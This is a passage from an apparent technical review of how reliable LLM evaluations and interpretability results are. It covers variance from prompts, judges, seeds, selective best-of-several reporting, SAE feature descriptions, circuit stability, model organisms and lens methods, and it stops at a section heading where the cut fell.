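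In three of the studies, Messing also tested the usual interval, which is based only on the spread between items. Each study had 45 combinations of prompt, temperature and judge (or tested model, for MMLU). For each combination, Messing computed the usual interval and a fuller one that used the variance components, then checked whether each contained the average over all the combinations (or the model's own average, for MMLU).

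| Task | Width of usual interval relative to fuller one | Coverage of usual interval | Coverage of fuller interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety judgments | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings, 1 to 5 | 59% | 49% | 93% |

The usual interval did well on MMLU because the choice of prompt had little effect on scores for two of the three models. It did worst on the ideology ratings, where changing the judge could move the average outside a narrow interval. The intervals and their targets used the same items, so this test doesn't account for random variation in which items were selected.

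Larger tests make the usual confidence interval less reliable. Messing simulated a case in which prompts, judges and temperatures had effects of similar size. The interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000.

### When prompt wording matters more

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2024) reported that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is the most extreme case among older models and is not an estimate of how much a typical change of wording affects a current model.

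Messing's small prompt components may be too low. A language model wrote the five wordings as paraphrases of one instruction, so Messing calls the estimates a lower bound. Two other 2026 studies that Messing cites found larger effects. In *BrittleBench*, Romanou and colleagues attributed up to half of the variance in performance to changes that preserved a prompt's meaning. In *Within-model vs between-prompt variability in large language models for creative tasks*, Haase and colleagues attributed 36% of the variance to prompts and 41% to the choice of model.

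Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, repeatedly asked models which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Moving the phrase "From your viewpoint as an investor in this startup" from the start of the original question to the end shifted GPT-4o's answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to four other wordings. Replacing "likely" with "probable" shifted them by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

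Other changes in the study had larger effects but altered the task or the information. Asking for an environmental activist's view instead of a founder's moved the result by 85 points, but the two might reasonably disagree. Saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one business model moved the result by about 13 points compared with naming an unknown backer, which is evidence of bias toward famous people rather than sensitivity to wording.

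Verdicts also depended on which language model was the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the first business model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.026 across six judges. But every verdict concerned the same pair of business models, so the judges had no differences between pairs to agree on. The study shows that an individual verdict can be unstable, but how well the judges rank business models would have to be tested on many of them.

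Models that judge images may be especially sensitive to prompt wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with an original prompt and with versions containing typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The researchers used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate an underlying quality from observed ratings. They measured how much the estimated quality varied among responses with the same rating, then calculated how much this spread changed between prompts, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. They considered a value below 0.10 acceptable.

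Most values for judges' sensitivity to prompt wording were below 0.30 on text tasks. On image tasks they ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 1.00 on every one. No model was acceptable on every criterion. More detailed instructions usually made text judges more consistent across wordings. The values show which judges are sensitive to prompts, but they aren't shares of variance, so we can't use them to tell whether prompts cause more error than the choice of judge.

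### Variation when a model answers again

Run-to-run variation matters most on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on three sets of mathematics problems, using 20 random seeds. It reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. The variation was especially large on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

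The larger figures for variation across seeds are probably ranges between the best and worst seeds. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points. A range of 15 points across 20 seeds would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models with one run each.

*DERELAB* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new reasoning problems from a seed. Eight models were tested on 20 versions, and the intraclass correlation between versions was 0.949. But each item being compared was a model under a particular test condition, so differences in difficulty between conditions counted as stable differences. This raises the correlation, which could be much lower for similar models compared under one condition.

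Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results. The model always chooses the highest-scoring token, but computers round numbers when calculating the scores, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in rounding can change the choice, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports three runs with different seeds at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect on how the model chooses tokens. It attributes the remaining differences to how the server groups requests, other server behavior, reduced numerical precision and GPU programs that don't repeat calculations exactly. The differences can be substantial. According to Messing, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and mitigating numerical sources of nondeterminism in LLM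 inference* that accuracy changed by up to 9 percentage points. Camuffo and colleagues repeated one prompt 100 times and found that GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first business model ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They report that the range persisted at temperature zero.

Close agreement between runs at temperature zero is also weak evidence of how the model behaves at other settings. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45 at temperature 1 will almost always give the first at temperature zero.

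### Variation when developers train a model again

Evidence on training seeds is scarcer, because each new observation requires another trained model. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, which gave ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The researchers found that task performance, internal representations and parameter changes during training were largely consistent across seeds, with some exceptions.

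*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) further trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more across three runs that differed only in their seed than it did after any change the researchers made to the data or training method. The seed had little effect on other results. All three models always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

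Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of variance, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model's design contributed to it. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, which might make training less repeatable. The two studies are compatible because training can be stable enough to produce broadly similar models and still vary enough to hide a small improvement from a new method.

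### Reporting the best of several results

The errors so far can raise or lower a score. If a developer tries several configurations and reports only the best, they raise it on average. Suppose K versions of a model have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The expected inflation of the best score is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where each Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Versions of one model often share part of their error, such as an advantage on particular questions. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't help the developer pick a lucky one. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is smaller by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The table uses a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

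| Versions tried | Expected maximum of Z | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

The formula assumes that all versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. If some versions are better, choosing the top scorer tends to pick a better one, but its reported score will still be too high on average.

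The best-known case of selective reporting involves Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

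Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations on the ideology ratings and found an average inflation of 0.26 on the 1-to-5 scale. Using eight prompts with one judge reduced the inflation by only 12%, while three judges with one prompt reduced it by 30%, and five prompts with three judges by 46%. These figures assume the developer can choose the judge. If a benchmark uses the same judge for everyone, a developer can't benefit from picking a generous one. Messing also says that trying 27 versions would inflate scores by roughly 40% more than trying ten, but the formula gives about 30%.

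Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each level of correlation, how many hidden versions the developer could have tried before a model's lead lost statistical support. In their examples, 27 correlated versions required the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the third-ranked model's lead would lack statistical support if the developer had tried as few as three versions.

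The correlation has to be calculated from errors in the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen tested five versions of a small Qwen model on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 when the score was the average of the two benchmark results, because the smaller mathematics test contributed 91% of the sampling variance. By the formula above, the inflation is more than twice as large at 0.46 as at 0.90. When the researchers treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92. The size of the correction therefore depends on what the evaluator wants the score to generalize to.

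### Which source matters most for which task

Messing suggests that the largest source of error tends to be the questions when there is an answer key, and disagreement between judges when quality is partly a matter of opinion. The other studies report exceptions for images, creative tasks and comparisons of training methods.

| Evaluation | Source to check first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
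| One model on a small test with an answer key | Questions and repeated runs | Strong, because few questions leave both errors large |
| Similar models on a large test with an answer key | Model × prompt | Suggestive, from three models and five prompts |
| AI judges of text | Judge × response | Moderate, although the share varies widely with the judges and scoring method |
| AI judges of images | Prompt wording | Limited, from one study that didn't compare prompts with other sources |
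| Creative tasks | Choice of model and prompt | Limited, from one study that didn't estimate interactions |
| Small changes to a training method | Training seed | Limited, from three runs of one model |

The pattern for judges is the best supported of the task-dependent patterns, but most of the evidence comes from Messing's own studies. These used English tasks and did not separate variation in a model's written reasoning from other run-to-run variation. They also can't show whether a benchmark's items cover everything it is supposed to measure.

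Evaluators can check the pattern on their own task with an inexpensive pilot. Messing compared the full ideology study, which cost $75, with a subset of its data equivalent to a $16 pilot (30 items, three prompts and five replications). For each scoring method, the largest component was the same in the subset and the full study. The error variance projected from the subset was within 6% of the full study's for paired comparisons but about 25% too low for ratings.

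## Sources of error in feature explanations and circuits

Scores for a model's internal parts usually depend on more choices than benchmark scores do. Recent studies have measured how much feature descriptions and circuits vary with the data and methods used to produce them, and how much the results change with a retrained SAE or a different language model.

### How reliable feature descriptions are

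In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues studied SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model described each feature from up to ten passages that activated it strongly, and a scoring model then tested the description in four ways:

- For the simulation score, it predicts how strongly the feature activates. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations.
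- For the detection score, it separates ten passages that activate the feature from ten that don't. A score of 0.5 is chance.
- For the fuzzing score, it judges whether highlighted words in a passage fit the description. Chance is again 0.5.
- For the purity score, it rates whether passages express the described concept. The score is high if those that do are also the ones with the strongest activations.

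Each experiment varied one choice. One varied the corpus, using the Pile (the mixed text the SAEs were trained on), C4 web text, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Another used five random draws of ten passages from each feature's top 100. A third used two explainers (the models that write the descriptions), and a fourth used the original wording of each description and three paraphrases. The table gives the ICC for each experiment, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

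| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Drawing new passages almost completely changes which features get high simulation or detection scores, while rewording the descriptions hardly matters. The descriptions stay much the same from one draw of passages to the next, so a researcher can't detect the instability in the scores by checking whether the descriptions agree.

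Fuzzing is unreliable even across paraphrases, which van der Ben and colleagues take as a sign that it responds to surface wording. But average fuzzing scores lie between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so the features may instead differ too little for any ranking to be stable. An ICC can't distinguish between these explanations.

The corpus results are also ambiguous, because a feature that fits its description on the Pile but not on code may simply be specialized. Specialization is a less likely explanation for the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The experiment also left out many of the most specialized features, because it compared only the 190 Pythia features that were active in all four corpora, out of 258 that were active in at least one.

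### What a negative ICC means

Van der Ben and colleagues describe the negative ICCs for draws as rankings that are "less consistent than chance". But an ICC estimate, like that of a variance component, can fall below zero by chance when the objects hardly differ. For draws, the researchers used the one-way form, ICC(1), which is

[MS(between) − MS(within)] / [MS(between) + (n_d − 1) MS(within)],

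where n_d is the number of draws and the two mean squares are between and within features. This form can also fall below zero if some draws give higher scores to every feature. Such a shift enters every feature's average equally, so it adds nothing to the differences between features, but it does add to the variation within each one:

E[MS(between)] = σ²(res) + n_d σ²(f)

E[MS(within)] = σ²(res) + σ²(d).

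Here σ²(f) is the variance between features, σ²(d) is the variance of the shifts that all features share, and σ²(res) is the remaining variance. The estimate tends to be negative whenever σ²(d) is larger than n_d σ²(f), even if some features consistently score higher than others.

The published averages show such a shift. Pythia's average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If passages were drawn independently for each of the 239 features, these averages would differ by only a few hundredths. Apertus, a different model with different features, has almost the same pattern, with averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. One likely reason is that a shared random seed picked passages from the same positions in every feature's ranked list.

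We can roughly remove the shared shift using the published averages and standard deviations. The consistency ICC for simulation is then about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, and for purity it is about 0.12 and 0.01. Rankings from one draw are close to useless, but they aren't worse than random. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a researcher would need to average about 22 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75 for simulation on Pythia, and for only one corpus.

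The shift also helps explain a striking example from the study. A Pythia feature for algebraic equations got nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Four of these are within 0.1 of the average for all features in the same draw. Most of the variation therefore has little to do with this feature, and subtracting each draw's average would remove it.

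### Which features reach the top ten

Researchers often select a few high-scoring features to inspect or to use for changing a model's behavior. To test how stable this selection is, van der Ben and colleagues took the k highest-scoring features under two conditions, A and B, and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

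They then divided J by k/(2N − k), approximately its value for random selections from N features, to get the lift. With 250 features and k = 10, this value is 0.02 and the highest possible lift is 49. A lift of 2 corresponds to less than one shared feature out of ten, although it sounds like a clear improvement on chance.

For simulation, the lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the top ten features from one draw did not help predict the top ten from another. For detection, the lift between paraphrases was about 43 on both models, which means the two top-ten lists shared roughly nine features.

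On Pythia, the two explainers' top-ten lists shared four features for simulation, three for fuzzing and six for purity, but only one for detection, even though detection had the highest ICC of the four. A probable cause is that detection scores are coarse. The scoring model gives yes-or-no answers on 20 passages, so scores move in steps of 0.05, which is about the standard deviation across features. Many features must therefore tie near tenth place, and one changed answer can move a feature in or out of the top ten. Testing each description on more passages would separate the tied features.

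### Whether the pipeline matters more than the SAE

The study's main conclusion is that the four pipeline choices together account for more variance than SAE architecture (Standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka). In the appendix's results for simulation on Pythia, draws account for 50% of the variance, corpora for 38%, explainers for 5%, paraphrases for 4% and architecture for 2%. Architecture's largest share is 15%, for detection on Apertus.

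These percentages are hard to interpret. They add up to about 100% without a component for stable differences between features, and some differ from those in the main text, which gives 59% for draws instead of 50%. The statistical model also has no interactions, so variation in individual features seems to have been counted in the pipeline components. For example, the model assigns paraphrasing 57% of the variance in fuzzing scores on Apertus. The average score stays between 0.514 and 0.528 across all four wordings, so that share must come from changes in the scores of individual features.

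A feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so the effect of architecture can only be measured by comparing the SAEs' averages. The headline comparison is therefore between noise in single features and differences between averages.

When researchers compare SAEs by their average scores, noise in single features mostly cancels, as it does in the D study's averages, but shifts shared across features remain. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across features, the difference between two averages of 250 features has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/250) = 0.027. The table shows the standard deviation of the average score on Pythia in each experiment, calculated from the published averages.

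| What varied | Levels | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | 5 | 0.239 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.127 |
| Corpus | 4 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Explainer | 2 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Architecture | 3 | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The main finding still holds, but for a narrower reason. Simulation and purity scores vary more with the draw than with the architecture. Fuzzing scores vary more with the corpus than with the architecture, and so do detection scores, though only slightly. The explainer matters less than the architecture for every metric. Readers therefore shouldn't compare simulation scores from two papers that used different draws or corpora.

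A comparison within one study is safer, because both SAEs go through the same pipeline and any shift that affects their scores equally cancels out. The Standard SAE on Pythia averaged 0.756 for simulation and the Matryoshka SAE 0.602. With about 250 features each, that gap is around five standard errors. Van der Ben and colleagues call it small to medium because Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation across features, is 0.44. But most of that standard deviation is probably noise, so d understates the gap relative to the true differences between features.

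The gap between architectures might still disappear on another corpus or draw, because the interaction between architecture and pipeline doesn't cancel in the comparison. The study varied each choice in a separate experiment, so it couldn't estimate this interaction. That would require scoring all three architectures on every corpus with several draws.

The Apertus results suggest that something else changed between experiments too. The same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus and explainer, had average simulation scores of 0.53, 0.67, 0.49 and 0.51 in four experiments, a range too wide to be chance. In the architecture comparison it scored 0.51, well below the Matryoshka SAE's 0.68, but its 0.67 from the explainer experiment would have made the two nearly equal. One possible cause is a change in the minimum number of activating passages required to include a feature, since a minimum of ten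 excluded about half of Apertus's features.

### Why circuits change with the data

To find a circuit, researchers treat a language model as a network of components joined by edges and ask which edges matter for a behavior. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat this as a problem of statistical estimation. They define the importance of an edge e as

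S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

Here x is an input and x′ is an altered version of it, such as the same sentence with a different name. M_e is the signal that the edge carries, and Y measures the output, for example by how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. S is the change in Y when the researcher runs the model on x but replaces this edge's signal with the one from x′.

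The edge score S depends on the input and on how the researcher altered it, so it is a random variable, not a fixed property of the edge. Its average over all relevant pairs of original and altered inputs corresponds to a universe score. Researchers estimate that average from a dataset, then apply a selection rule to decide which edges belong to the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for edges in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half its mean. Exact scores take a lot of compute, so most studies use edge attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients without rerunning the model for every edge. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

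An edge's average score can be reliable even when the score varies widely across inputs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. Most of the instability in circuits probably comes from the selection rule, which keeps or drops each edge depending on whether its score passes a cutoff. A tiny change in score can add or remove an edge close to that cutoff.

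The researchers measured the effect on circuits by resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeating the whole search each time. They used three tasks: indirect object identification (choosing the right name to complete a sentence), subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the edge sets of pairs of circuits, and the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

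| Task | Model | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
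| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The Llama circuits are less stable than those of GPT-2 small, and on two of the three tasks they also disagree with the full model on most inputs. A researcher would have reason to reject the circuits for those two tasks even if every resample gave the same one. Overlap can also be low because the circuits are small. If a resample replaces one edge of a six-edge circuit, the Jaccard index falls to 5/7, or 0.71.

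Averaged over all the tasks and models, the index was 0.56 for resampled data, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement task, so these averages cover different tasks. For the five task-model combinations included in all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands changes in prompts better than individual edges withstand sampling noise. But a newly generated dataset has its own sampling noise, so all else being equal, it should produce circuits that vary at least as much as those from resampling. The circuit error for indirect objects on Llama-3.2-1B also fell from 0.66 with resampling to 0.15 with new datasets. The tests may therefore have differed in some other way, such as dataset size, and the ranking of the three sources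 is uncertain.

### When different circuits work equally well

Changing the method can alter a circuit without making it less accurate. Méloux and colleagues searched for the later-year circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings. Six of the circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The smallest and largest of these six shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.09. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since the index couldn't have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one.

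When two equally good methods find different circuits for how a model compares years, the disagreement counts against a claim that either circuit is how the model does it. Both circuits can still be correct if the claim is only that each one is enough to reproduce most of the behavior.

There may also be no single correct circuit. Models can contain backup components that do the same job, so several distinct circuits may fit the evidence even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and distinguish it from the instability they measured in the estimates. The overlaps between GPT-2 circuits sometimes form separate clusters. Several alternative circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a few edges close to the cutoff.

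Larger datasets would help to separate sampling error from real differences between circuits. If the circuits converge as the data grow, the differences were sampling error. If they form several distinct groups, the model probably has more than one circuit for the task. Researchers can also take the edges found in only one of the circuits and remove them from the full model. If the behavior persists when either circuit's unique edges are removed but not when both sets are, the circuits are backups for each other. If it persists with both sets removed, those edges weren't needed.

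Two circuits can be equally accurate and still behave differently. If each fails on 20% of inputs, they could disagree with each other on up to 40%, because they may fail on different inputs. Comparing their answers on each input would show whether they behave alike.

Circuits for the same task can also share a stable core of edges. In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied several settings at once and obtained 330 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. It would be reasonable to make claims about those seven edges and to report how often each of the others appeared.

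### Features found by retrained SAEs

Studies of feature descriptions usually treat the features as fixed, but a retrained SAE may contain different ones. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched features separately by encoder and decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

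*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their approach, counts a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Only 30% of features were shared across two seeds for an SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Paulo and Belrose found higher shares for smaller models and smaller SAEs.

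The pairing method seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaced one-to-one pairing with matching each feature to its nearest neighbor in the other SAE, and the two methods matched almost the same features (an overlap of 0.978). Training length matters much more. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counted two features as matching only if their similarity was above 0.9, which means an angle of less than about 26 degrees. The share of matching features between seeds rose during training and reached 20% after 200 million activations. SAEs trained repeatedly on a sample of only 12,288 activations had almost no features in common. A low match rate can therefore mean that the SAEs were trained on too little data. The 20% and 30% figures aren't comparable because the thresholds and models differ.

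That study also trained two SAEs from the same initial weights but with the data in a different order. By the end of training, only 30% of their features matched, though the two SAEs were still more alike than SAEs with different initial weights.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the apparent stability gains of archetypal SAEs, an earlier design, came from shared initial weights. Its own method, which aligns each feature's encoder and decoder, raised the average similarity between features from different seeds. A fair test of any method meant to make features more consistent has to give every SAE different initial weights, and even consistent features may not be the correct ones.

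Researchers could avoid retraining if they could predict which features will recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested six statistics on SAEs for the small model Pythia-70m, with three seeds. The best single predictor was neighbor crowding, a measure of how densely other features surround a given one. A researcher could use such a statistic to decide which features to check first, but three seeds on one small model aren't enough to justify skipping the check.

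Seeds affect comparisons of architectures too. Van der Ben and colleagues used one trained SAE for each architecture and language model, so part of the difference they attribute to architecture may come from the training run. An SAE's average description score could be stable across seeds even if most individual features change, but testing this requires several SAEs per architecture, trained with different seeds.

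### When the language model is the facet

Most interpretability methods are meant to work on many language models, so the choice of model is a facet. One common test uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unusual behavior. Because the researchers know the behavior, they can check whether a method finds it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues asked how much the result depends on how a model organism was made. They trained 61 models with seven methods, using two small base models and three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. A stronger behavior might be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until nearly all the models with a given behavior showed it about equally often.

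Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in these models but 16.3% of the time in new models trained on their outputs, even when the strength of the behavior was matched. The training method that made a behavior easiest to find varied with the behavior, the interpretability technique and sometimes the base model. Diluting the training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

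By contrast, changing the order of the training data hardly affected the results, so getting similar scores after retraining with new data orders doesn't show that a result holds for model organisms in general. But Szablewski and colleagues tested data order only on the cake behavior, which their techniques rarely detected, so the scores had little room to vary.

A benchmark with one model organism per behavior has only one level of an important facet, how the model was made. The study shows that scores on such a benchmark may not carry over to models made in other ways. It gives less direct evidence about whether the ranking of interpretability techniques would change, because it scored some of them on different scales. The base models had only about a billion parameters, and larger models with harmful behaviors might give different results.

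The effects of steering methods, which change a model's behavior by editing its computation as it runs, also vary widely between models. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The original studies had each used only a few models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. For the first, the researcher builds a function vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) on prompts with examples, then adds it to the activations for a prompt without any. For the second, a task vector, the researcher replaces an activation with one from a prompt that has examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy of both methods with that of prompts containing five worked examples, on 11 tasks such as translating words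 and naming capitals. With the original settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Choosing the best settings for each combination raised this share to 52%, compared with 35% for task vectors.

The 52% figure is probably too high. The search covered up to 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer, or about 2,000 settings for a model with 32 layers. Picking the highest score from so many settings, each tested on only 50 word pairs, inflates the result, as with the best-of-several results in the previous section. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even with this advantage.

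The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favoring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, the family used in the original study, and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. Accuracy didn't change on five models and fell on three, even though the researchers had again chosen the best settings for each.

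Testing 36 models is a large improvement on testing two or three, but the 36 results aren't independent, because models are nested in families that often share training data and design. A researcher making claims about language models in general should estimate the variance between families as well as between models, and should add models from new families rather than more versions from the same one.

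## How lens readouts depend on the fitting corpus and the tokens scored

With most lenses, the highest-scoring tokens depend on the fitting corpus as well as the activation, so two researchers who fit a lens on different corpora can get different tokens from the same activation. This matters because researchers usually take those tokens as evidence of what the model is processing at that point.

### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

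To choose its next token, a language model normalizes its final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. The logit lens applies the same steps to an activation h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The logit lens has no parameters of its own, so it has no fitting corpus. It assumes that every layer represents information the same way the final layer does. This assumption fails in early layers, where the output is often meaningless.

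Before decoding an activation, the tuned lens applies a linear map and adds a constant vector. Researchers train both separately for each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that this training can hide intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward and skipped Mars. In early layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

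Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an intermediate activation would affect the model's final activations. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t contains the derivative of every number in the final activation at position t′ with respect to every number in the layer-ℓ activation at position t. The lens uses the average of this matrix over positions and texts:

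J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and texts

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The condition t′ ≥ t is needed because a token can affect only its own position and later ones. A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way it uses the word in that text. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency.

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect because the lens isn't meant to predict the output.

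### Where chance enters the fit

Computing J_ℓ from a fixed set of texts involves no random step, so a refit is useful only if it uses new texts. A tuned lens can also vary with its training seed.

Suppose a researcher samples n texts independently from a corpus. Let s² be the variance of a single text's Jacobian, added up over all the entries of the matrix. The error variance of the fitted lens is then s²/n, and the expected squared distance between two fits on separate samples is 2s²/n. For fits on two different corpora, A and B, the expected squared distance is

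D² + s²_A/n + s²_B/n,

where D² is the squared distance between the lenses that unlimited text of each kind would produce. More text shrinks the sampling terms but not D². To estimate the sampling terms, a researcher needs at least two fits per corpus.

A report should also state the choices made in fitting the lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried holding the model's attention pattern constant, measuring effects at the next-to-last layer instead of the last, and taking medians instead of means because the Jacobians sometimes include extreme values. Their results were fairly consistent across these variants.

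The published formula averages over the later positions t′, but the accompanying pseudocode sums over them. For texts of equal length, summing gives every pair of positions the same weight, and the normalization step removes the difference in overall scale. Averaging over t′ for each t, and then over t, gives more weight to a token's effect on its own position. In a text of 128 tokens, these same-position pairs would receive 4.2% of the total weight instead of 1.6%.

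### How much text a fit needs

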